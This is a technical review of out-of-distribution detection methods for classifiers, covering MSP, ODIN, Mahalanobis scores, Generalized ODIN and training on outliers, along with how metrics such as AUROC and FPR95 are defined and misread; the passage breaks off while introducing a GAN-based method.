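# Out-of-distribution detection methods: supervised detectors, pseudo-outliers, self-supervision and uncertainty scores

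## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, will label any picture as one or the other, even a picture of an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may even do so with high confidence, because an aeroplane that looks like neither animal can still have features that separate cats from dogs.

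An out-of-distribution detector decides whether to accept each input to a classifier. If it accepts the input, the classifier's label stands. Otherwise, it raises an alarm. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier to which users upload selfies and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike any in its training.

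### Which differences count

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. That leaves open what makes a source different, and researchers use the term for two quite separate things. A covariate shift changes how inputs look while their correct labels stay the same; *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) lists weather, lighting and sensor noise as causes. A semantic shift brings in classes the model never learned, such as the aeroplane. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) states the distinction in probabilities. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. Under a covariate shift $p(x)$ changes between training and use, but $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label given the input, does not. Under a semantic shift $p(y \mid x)$ changes, because new labels turn up,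 while $p(x)$ stays roughly the same. (Yang and colleagues differ on the last point: new classes, they note, bring a change in $p(x)$ with them.)

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs nearly 40 detectors under common rules, counts a blurred photograph of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. A detector that rejects the photograph has therefore made a mistake. Yang and colleagues take the same view of most tasks but allow exceptions. A medical classifier, for example, may need to be cautious enough to reject any scan that differs from its training data, whatever the reason. The same rejection can therefore be an error in one study and a success in another, so a result is hard to interpret unless the study states which kind of shift the detector was meant to find. In deployment, changes in image conditions and new kinds of object also occur together,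 since fog can obscure both known and unknown objects. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* tested this situation using ImageNet and found that detectors built around the training distribution dropped to about chance level.

### From a picture to an alarm

The network inside a classifier first turns an image into a vector of numbers, its features, which researchers usually read off just before the last layer. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

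$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose the cat-dog classifier gives a picture a logit of 2 for cat and 7 for dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.7% for cat and 99.3% for dog. Logits of −3 and 2 produce the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 5 in both cases. A picture with weak evidence for both classes can therefore get as high a softmax probability as a clear portrait of a dog.

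A scoring function $S(x)$ gives each input a single number, computed from the classifier's features, logits or probabilities. The simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the top class. The detector accepts the input if $S(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and flags it as OOD otherwise. (Some authors flip the sign, so that a high score means OOD and the inequality is reversed.) A developer can set $\tau$ without any outliers, for example by choosing the value at which the detector accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs.

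In theory, the best score is the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the density of ID inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector with the same false alarm rate catches more outliers than one that thresholds this ratio. But $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, because nobody knows in advance which outliers will appear. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, describe a family of methods as different guesses at $p_{\text{out}}$. They note that scoring inputs by $p_{\text{in}}$ alone amounts to guessing that outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs, which is a poor description of almost all real images and text.

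### What the developer has to go on

Detectors differ in what they use to make up for the missing $p_{\text{out}}$. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into three settings by the data available, and these settings apply to images as well as text.

- **Outliers available.** The developer has examples of OOD inputs alongside labelled ID data and can train on the contrast. One way is to give the classifier an extra class for "none of the above"; another is to train it towards a uniform prediction on the outliers.
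- **No outliers, but class labels.** The developer trains a classifier on the ID classes and derives a score from its outputs or features, or else manufactures artificial outliers (pseudo-outliers) from the ID data.
- **Neither.** Only unlabelled ID data exist. Methods here estimate how probable an input is, or how badly a model reconstructs it, or train on a task whose labels come from the data themselves.

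Training on real outliers usually gives the best results, according to Lang and colleagues, but they are expensive to collect and no collection covers every kind. A detector trained on a small, unrepresentative sample may do badly on other outliers. The first two settings are also less distinct than they seem, because many scores have adjustable parameters that can be tuned on outliers. Zhang and colleagues list several early papers that chose these parameters using the same ID and OOD samples as the final test. OpenOOD v1.5 reserves separate OOD images for tuning, from classes absent from the test. This is fairer, but a method tuned this way still relies on outliers, even if it never trained on any.

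The word "supervised" can be confusing here because it can refer to using class labels or to having access to OOD data. In *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) call a detector supervised if it uses the class labels of the ID data or a classifier trained on them. In their example, the training set consists of unlabelled white pentagons that all point the same way, so a pentagon at another angle is OOD because direction never varied in training. If the training images are labelled "pentagon", however, the rotated figure belongs to a known class. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also use "supervised" in this sense, and warn in a footnote that readers might take it to mean access to OOD data.

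This report uses that other meaning. A supervised detector is trained or tuned with examples marked as outliers, and an unsupervised detector gets no real outliers, whether or not it uses class labels. Plain MSP is therefore supervised in the vocabulary of Doorenbos and colleagues but unsupervised in this report.

Anomaly detection and open-set recognition address much the same problem as OOD detection. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group, regardless of class, and looks for departures of either kind, such as a scratch on a factory part or a foreign object. Li and colleagues note that anomalies can also be rare members of the training distribution. Doorenbos and colleagues mention the Norwegian Lundehund, an uncommon breed that would be rare in any set of dog photographs but is still a dog. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and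 reject unknown ones, which Yang and colleagues regard as the same problem as OOD detection in classification. The remaining differences are mostly matters of convention. Open-set tests usually divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD tests take outliers from other datasets, and open-set researchers discourage extra training data. Like open-set recognition, OOD detection involves both classifying and rejecting inputs, and when class labels are missing it uses the methods of anomaly detection.

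### The usual datasets, near and far

Four image datasets recur throughout the literature. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 classes. The two datasets share no classes, but some of their classes are similar. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) give CIFAR-100's pickup trucks as an example in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. SVHN contains small colour images of house numbers, and its classes are the ten digits. ImageNet-1k has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

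A standard experiment trains a classifier on one of these collections and uses another as the outliers in testing. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, OpenOOD v1.5 classes CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, because both show particular objects, and SVHN as far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet-1k too varied for grouping by meaning, so they grouped its outlier datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Low near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore partly a result of how the groups were chosen.

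Zhang, Xiao and colleagues define near and far outliers differently. They call outliers near if only the classes differ, and far if the style or domain also changes substantially. In practice, they make near-OOD tests by splitting the classes of one dataset and far-OOD tests by pairing two datasets. Tests with the same label can therefore differ considerably in difficulty. Later work also found flaws in the test images themselves.

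### AUROC and AUPR

To evaluate a detector, researchers score a mixture of ID and OOD test inputs and check how well the scores separate them. The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each point on this curve shows, for one threshold, the share of positives the detector gets right and the share of negatives it mistakes for positives. The AUROC equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting one half. If three ID pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD pictures score 0.7 and 0.3, the detector ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

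Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, show that AUROC stays the same whichever group counts as positive. AUROC also needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less informative about a detector in use, which has one. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best false-positive rate for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. In the harder cases, though, a detector could separate clean from anomalous scores well while its score was still slow to cross the threshold set for deployment.

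The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that are flagged. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common the positive class is, and random guessing scores roughly that class's share of the test set. In one text experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on six Reuters news subjects and used two others as outliers. The same scores gave an AUROC of 92%, an AUPR of 100% with ID as the positive class, and an AUPR of 56% with OOD as the positive class. The 56% is more impressive than the 100% because guessing would have scored 4.5% with OOD as the positive class and 95% with ID. An AUPR is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing which class is positive and how common it is in the test set.

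### FPR95 and its two meanings

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes a detector at one threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and an FPR95 of 35% means that the detector accepts 35 of every 100 OOD inputs. This report uses that definition except where a study defines FPR95 differently.

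This definition of FPR95 treats ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts as ID. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich instead treat OOD as the positive class. They set the threshold to detect 95% of outliers, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. Setting that threshold requires a sample of outliers, whereas the first version needs only ID data.

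Two papers from May 2026, *What Information Matters?* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, still define FPR95 in opposite ways. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, mixes the two definitions. It uses OOD as the positive class but sets the threshold so that 95% of ID data is classified correctly, which belongs to the convention that treats ID as positive.

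Whether ID or OOD data counts as the positive class can change a result substantially. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so, and it scores the same CIFAR-10 detector both ways. Against Textures, a collection of surface patterns, FPR95 was 46% with ID as positive and 67% with OOD as positive. Against SVHN, it was 25% with ID as positive and 19% with OOD as positive. No fixed correction converts one kind of figure into the other, so comparing results across papers requires checking each paper's definition first.

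### How many alarms are right

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes account of how rare outliers are. Take 10,000 inputs of which 100 are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and an FPR95 of 35%. The detector flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which makes 495 false alarms. It misses 35 of the outliers and catches 65. Of its 560 alarms, about 12% are right. Had the 35% come from a paper that treats OOD as the positive class, the same stream would look very different:

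| An FPR95 of 35% on 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD | ID as positive class | OOD as positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers caught | 65 | 95 |
| False alarms | 495 | 3,465 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 12% | 3% |

The general rule needs only three quantities. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $c$ the share of OOD inputs the detector catches and $a$ the share of ID inputs it flags by mistake, then

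$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)a}$$

With $c = 0.65$ and $a = 0.05$, as in the first column, precision is 93% on a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. It falls to 72% with one outlier for every five ID inputs, the ratio Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used in their experiments, and to 12% when outliers make up 1% of inputs. The detector and its AUROC are the same in all three cases, which is why *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too good when outliers are rare.

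*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports the same base-rate problem for detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, about 57% of one detector's alerts would be right, against 13% for an ensemble of several detectors, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The paper recommends deriving the threshold from the base rate expected in use. In the stream of 10,000, a team that wanted half its alarms to be right while still catching 65 outliers could have at most 65 false alarms, instead of 495. It would have to accept about 99.3% of ID inputs instead of 95%, and with any real detector, that more lenient threshold would let more outliers through.

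## 2016–2018: Reading a classifier's confidence

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a detection score. It requires no retraining and no outlier examples. Detectors that use a classifier's outputs in this way are the earliest and still the most cited family, according to *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between detectors.

### What the MSP can and cannot detect

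Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MSP on images, text and speech. These are some of their results:

| Training data | Outliers | Mean MSP on outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| 15 internet newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Newspaper text, labelled by part of speech | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |
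| English speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The digit classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a probability of being right. Real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC was still 90%. The MSP can therefore rank inputs usefully even when it is a poor measure of confidence. But the ranking was weak on weblogs, which resemble newspaper text.

A second speech experiment showed another limit of the MSP, which mainly responds to inputs that confuse the classifier and can miss unusual inputs that don't. Background noise raised one network's error rate only slightly, from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the MSP averaged an AUROC of 80% across several noises and Chinese speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel then added a module that learned to distinguish clean training examples from artificially distorted ones. It averaged 97%, although its training distortions differed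 from the test noises.

The same property makes the MSP good at catching ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10 it separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 93%. Many later detectors beat the MSP on outliers but are worse at catching mistakes, as *VOLTA* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

### Why confidence misleads but still ranks

Part of the problem is the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. There is also a problem with what the probability means. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, point out that a classifier trained only on ID data gives the chance of each label *assuming the input is ID*. Write $d_{\text{in}}$ for the event that it is:

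$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

Suppose a picture has a 10% chance of being in-distribution (ID) and a 9% chance of being both ID and a dog. A classifier that assumes every picture is ID should then give "dog" a probability of 0.09/0.10, or 90%. That is correct under the assumption, but a detector has to estimate whether the picture is ID.

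*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give confident predictions far from their training data. These networks are made of linear pieces. Once an input moves far enough in one direction, it stays on a single piece, where the gaps between logits generally grow with distance and push the top probability towards 100%.

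Despite this flaw, the MSP does better than chance in practice. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that its AUROC ranges from 75% to 99%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They note that the proof about ReLU networks relies on magnifying an input without limit, whereas pixel values are bounded. They also give two reasons why unfamiliar images tend to get lower confidence.

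One is how training arranges the classes. It pushes each class's features into a tight cluster and spreads the clusters evenly around the origin, which leaves a large low-confidence region between them. Pearce and colleagues tested this by fixing the last layer of a small digit classifier in various arrangements and training the rest. Every version classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only those with an evenly spread or freely trained last layer detected pictures of clothing well.

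The other reason is that a network learns to extract the patterns that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks those patterns or has them in odd combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter. Shorter features shrink the logits and flatten the softmax. When the MSP fails on standard image tests, the main cause is usually that the outliers' features lie among those of the training images, not that they lie far away where the network is wrongly confident.

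### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the MSP but changed the calculation around it. Their detector, ODIN, first divides every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

It then works out how a change in each pixel would affect the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

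$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

Finally, ODIN runs the altered image through the network and uses $\max_k S_k(\tilde{x};T)$ as the score. The classifier's label still comes from the original image.

A three-class example shows what the temperature does. A dog picture has logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, and an outlier has logits of 6, 3 and 3. At $T=1$ the dog picture scores 88% and the outlier 91%, so the MSP ranks them the wrong way round. The dog picture scores lower because cats look like dogs, so its cat logit is also high. At $T=1000$ the scores are 33.47% and 33.40%, which is the right order, and the small gap doesn't matter because detection depends only on the order.

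The reversal happens because a high temperature makes the score depend on the average gap between the top logit and all the others:

$$U_1(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat y}\big[f_{\hat y}(x) - f_i(x)\big]$$

In the example, this average is 6 for the dog and 3 for the outlier. Liang and colleagues found that raising $T$ above about 100 made little further difference. Temperature scaling is also a standard way to make probabilities match actual accuracy, but that use calls for much lower temperatures, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). With only two classes, changing the temperature cannot change the ranking of inputs, because each input has only one gap.

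The change to the pixels reverses an adversarial attack, which alters an image slightly to make the classifier wrong. For small $\varepsilon$, the effect on the score is approximately

$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) \rVert_1$$

The last term measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the pixels. Liang and colleagues found that this sensitivity tends to be higher for ID images, so the same small change raises their scores more. A large $\varepsilon$ makes the approximation inaccurate and can make detection worse.

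ODIN cut the FPR95 of a 100-layer DenseNet image network trained on CIFAR-10 from 34.7% to 4.3% when the outliers were crops from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The FPR95 fell from 82.2% to 44.3% when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the outliers were shrunken TinyImageNet images.

The gain almost disappeared when the outliers were new classes from the same dataset. When Liang and colleagues trained DenseNet on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers, the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. The best settings in that test were $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0002$, which is nearly plain MSP. In one case the network produced very similar outputs for a red pepper, which was an outlier, and an apple, which was one of its training classes.

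### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector that uses the classifier's features instead of its outputs. It measures how far the input is from the nearest class, whereas the softmax compares classes with one another.

Let $z(x)$ be the features of an input. The method computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how features vary around their class means:

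$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z(x_i)-\mu_c)(z(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance adjusts for how much the training features normally vary in each direction. A deviation of five units counts for much less in a direction where they often differ by that much than in one where they hardly vary.

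This score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by showing that it leads to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. That does not prove that real features are Gaussian, but assigning test images to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

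Two additions complete the detector. Like ODIN, it alters the pixels slightly, this time to raise $M$. It also computes a score $M_\ell$ at several layers $\ell$ of the network, because earlier layers often separated outliers better than the last one, and adds them with weights $\alpha_\ell$:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

The weights come from logistic regression, a simple classifier that here learns to tell ID examples from OOD ones.

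### Tuning on the outliers to be detected

Both detectors leave the classifier unchanged, but they were supervised in this report's sense because their original tests used real outliers for tuning. For each outlier dataset, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and chose the best of 210 combinations of $T$ and $\varepsilon$. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the outlier dataset to choose $\varepsilon$ and fit the layer weights.

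Lee and colleagues' results for ResNet, another image network, show how much of the performance came with tuned parts. The network had learned CIFAR-10, and the outliers were SVHN's house numbers. (They report the share of outliers caught, which is 100% minus the FPR95 given here.)

| Detector | Tuned on SVHN images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Nothing | 68% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | Nothing | 45% |
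| ODIN | Temperature and pixel change | 13% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | Layer weights | 9% |
| Mahalanobis with pixel change | Size of the change | 8% |
| Mahalanobis with both | Both | 4% |

Using different images for tuning and testing stops a detector from memorising individual pictures, but the detector is still tuned on the kind of outlier it will be tested on. The layer weights, in particular, can reflect any difference between the in-distribution and outlier datasets, including differences that would be useless for detecting outliers from another dataset. The published tables also use new settings for each outlier dataset, whereas a deployed detector has to use one group of settings for all inputs.

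Lee and colleagues also tuned both detectors on adversarially altered ID images instead of real outliers. In the SVHN test above, the full Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 rose from 4% to 24%, and ODIN's from 13% to 60%. About half of the Mahalanobis detector's improvement over its untuned version therefore depended on tuning with SVHN images. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 rose from 8% to 58%, and ODIN's from 37% to 88%, worse than plain MSP's 80%. For DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, however, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 rose only from 9% to 10%.

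Liang and colleagues had already argued that the choice of tuning set hardly mattered. For DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of seven tuning sets, including two of pure noise, gave an FPR95 of 4.3% against TinyImageNet crops, and the seventh gave 6.6%. But the tuning and test sets came from the same small group of scene, object and noise datasets, which did not include SVHN. Even within that group, one tuning set doubled the FPR95 on another collection of scenes, from 6.3% to 12.6%.

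### A test with a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed OD-test, which always takes the tuning outliers and the test outliers from different datasets. The first of three datasets supplies the ID data, and the second supplies the outliers for tuning. The detector then has to separate the first from the third, which it has never seen. The team ran more than 10,000 experiments on image collections ranging from handwritten digits to 96-by-96-pixel photographs, with 308 combinations of three datasets for each method. For comparison, they also ran the usual test on 46 pairs of datasets.

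The clearest failure was a network trained directly to tell ID images from the tuning outliers. It separated those two datasets almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third, where guessing would score 50%. In general, the more closely a method could fit the tuning outliers, the more the two-dataset test overstated its accuracy.

ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. Comparing an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training image beat the MSP on average in both kinds of test. A more accurate classifier did not reliably make a better detector. ResNet classified images better than VGG, an older network, but the MSP and ODIN detected outliers better with VGG.

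These accuracies are not directly comparable with AUROC or FPR95. Shafaei and colleagues also used the second dataset to set each detector's threshold, so some of the errors on the third may come from a badly placed threshold rather than poor ranking. Setting the threshold on ID data alone would avoid that problem. Shafaei and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis detector, but their results give reason for caution about fitted parameters such as its layer weights.

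### Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues cited this concern and aimed to tune the detectors without outliers. They fixed $T$ at 1,000 for ordinary ODIN and gave every layer equal weight in the Mahalanobis detector. To choose $\varepsilon$, they tried six values and kept the one that gave held-out ID images the highest total score.

Their own detector, Generalized ODIN, also changes the classifier. It replaces each logit with a fraction whose two parts the network learns together:

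$$f_k(x) = \frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)}$$

Following the earlier formula for $p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x)$, the numerator $h_k(x)$ should behave like the chance that the input is ID *and* belongs to class $k$, and the denominator $g(x)$ like the chance that it is ID. In the version that Hsu and colleagues chose as the most robust, $h_k$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for the class. The network computes $g$, a number between 0 and 1, from the features, so $g$ acts as a temperature set for each input. The detector uses $\max_k h_k(x)$ as its score and ignores $g$. Hsu and colleagues say only that this structure encourages the two parts to take on their intended meanings, and nothing forces them to.

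The table gives the FPR95 for DenseNet, with shrunken TinyImageNet images. "Tuned" means tuned on the outliers in that row.

| ID data and outliers | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, no outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, no outliers | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 8% | 48% | 5% | 9% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 14% | 51% | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 57% | 41% | 13% | 18% | 7% |
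| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 29% | 65% | 18% | 57% | 23% |

Generalized ODIN beat both tuned detectors in three of the four rows without using any outliers. The tuned figures come from Lee and colleagues, who trained their own networks. This may help explain why ODIN did better without outliers in the third row. Generalized ODIN requires retraining, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.0% to 75.9% with DenseNet.

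The results were much less encouraging when only the classes changed. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of object from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in several styles. When the test was to detect quick drawings of the *same* objects, Generalized ODIN had an AUROC of 97%, compared with 79% for the MSP. When the test was to detect photographs of *new* objects, Generalized ODIN scored 70% and the MSP scored 75%. The untuned Mahalanobis detector scored 54%, close to guessing. The newer scores were better at detecting a change of style (a covariate shift) than an unknown class. Much of the improvement on drawings would count as false alarms if the classifier were meant to accept drawings of familiar objects.

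Tuning on chosen outliers remained common. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that changing the tuning dataset could still change which of several recent detectors performed best. They instead leave out some training classes, train a network on the rest and use the missing classes as outliers for tuning. They repeat this with different classes, average the results and apply the resulting settings to a detector on the original network, which was trained on every class. This worked better than tuning on noise or adversarial images for detectors with many adjustable parameters, though the choice of tuning method made little difference for detectors with few.

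## 2016–2019: Training on outliers, collected or made by generative networks

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector use outliers to choose a few settings and leave the classifier unchanged. A developer who has examples of outliers can also train the network on them, but this increases the risk of fitting those particular outliers too closely.

### An extra class for everything else

The most direct method gives a classifier with $K$ classes one more, meaning "none of these". Training then minimises

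$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\big[-\log p(K+1 \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on ID examples. The second term is small when the network assigns the training outliers to the extra class. The probability of that class serves as the outlier score. A simpler variant trains a separate network with only two outputs, ID and OOD.

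An extra class is useful in dialogue systems. A voice assistant sorts each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as setting an alarm, but users often ask for things it can't do. CLINC150, a standard dataset for this problem, has 15,000 training requests covering 150 intents. Its test set has 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 unsupported ones. In *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019) add that a large number of irrelevant outliers unbalances the training data, in addition to the usual problems of cost and coverage.

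An experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, shows how badly an extra class can work on new kinds of outlier. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as the extra class. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the detector caught 99.6% of house numbers. It caught practically none of the images from TinyImageNet, none of the scenes from another collection, LSUN, and no Gaussian noise. An ordinary classifier scored with the MSP caught about 14% of the TinyImageNet and LSUN images, which is poor but better than nothing. (The text of the paper gives SVHN as the ID data for this experiment, but the table of results matches the CIFAR-10 network.)

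Li and colleagues repeated the idea in 2025 on a very small scale. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and filled the extra class with cups and skyscrapers. The remaining CIFAR-100 classes were the test outliers. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers, which makes sense because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class. A real developer would use far more than two classes of training outliers, so the test is better evidence of how the method fails than of how often it fails. But Shafaei and colleagues' binary detector failed in the same way even when trained on whole datasets of outliers.

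### Uniform predictions instead of an extra class

Lee and colleagues, the same four researchers who later built the Mahalanobis detector, preferred to keep the original classes and train the classifier to be unsure about outliers. Their "confidence loss" is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

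Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of $1/K$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction is from uniform:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k}$$

Suppose a cat-dog classifier sees an aeroplane during training. If it predicts 50% cat and 50% dog, the divergence is zero. If it predicts 99% dog, the divergence is about 1.6, and training pushes the prediction back towards 50%. After training, the detector uses the MSP alone, which should now be low for outliers.

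When real images served as training outliers, the results depended heavily on which dataset the network learned and which supplied the outliers. A network trained on SVHN's house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as outliers, detected essentially all the images from TinyImageNet and LSUN, neither of which it had seen. When Lee and colleagues swapped the datasets, the CIFAR-10 network detected nearly all the house numbers but only about 10% of the TinyImageNet and LSUN images, slightly fewer than with ordinary training. They suggest that house numbers don't cover the range of outliers in the test. CIFAR-10's photographs are far more varied, and house numbers are easy to separate from almost any photograph.

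### Making outliers with a second network

Lee and colleagues avoided depending on a particular collection of outliers by generating their own with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network $G$ turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator network $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts $D$ to separate real images from generated ones, and adjusts $G$ to raise $D$'s estimate for the generated ones, so the generated images gradually come to resemble the real data.

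Lee and colleagues wanted images at the edge of the training data. They had seen the advantage of nearby outliers in an experiment with two classes of points on a plane. A classifier trained with 100 outliers scattered across a wide square remained confident in large areas around the data, while one trained with 100 outliers from a smaller square, closer to the data, was confident only where there were training points.

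Their method trains all three networks together:

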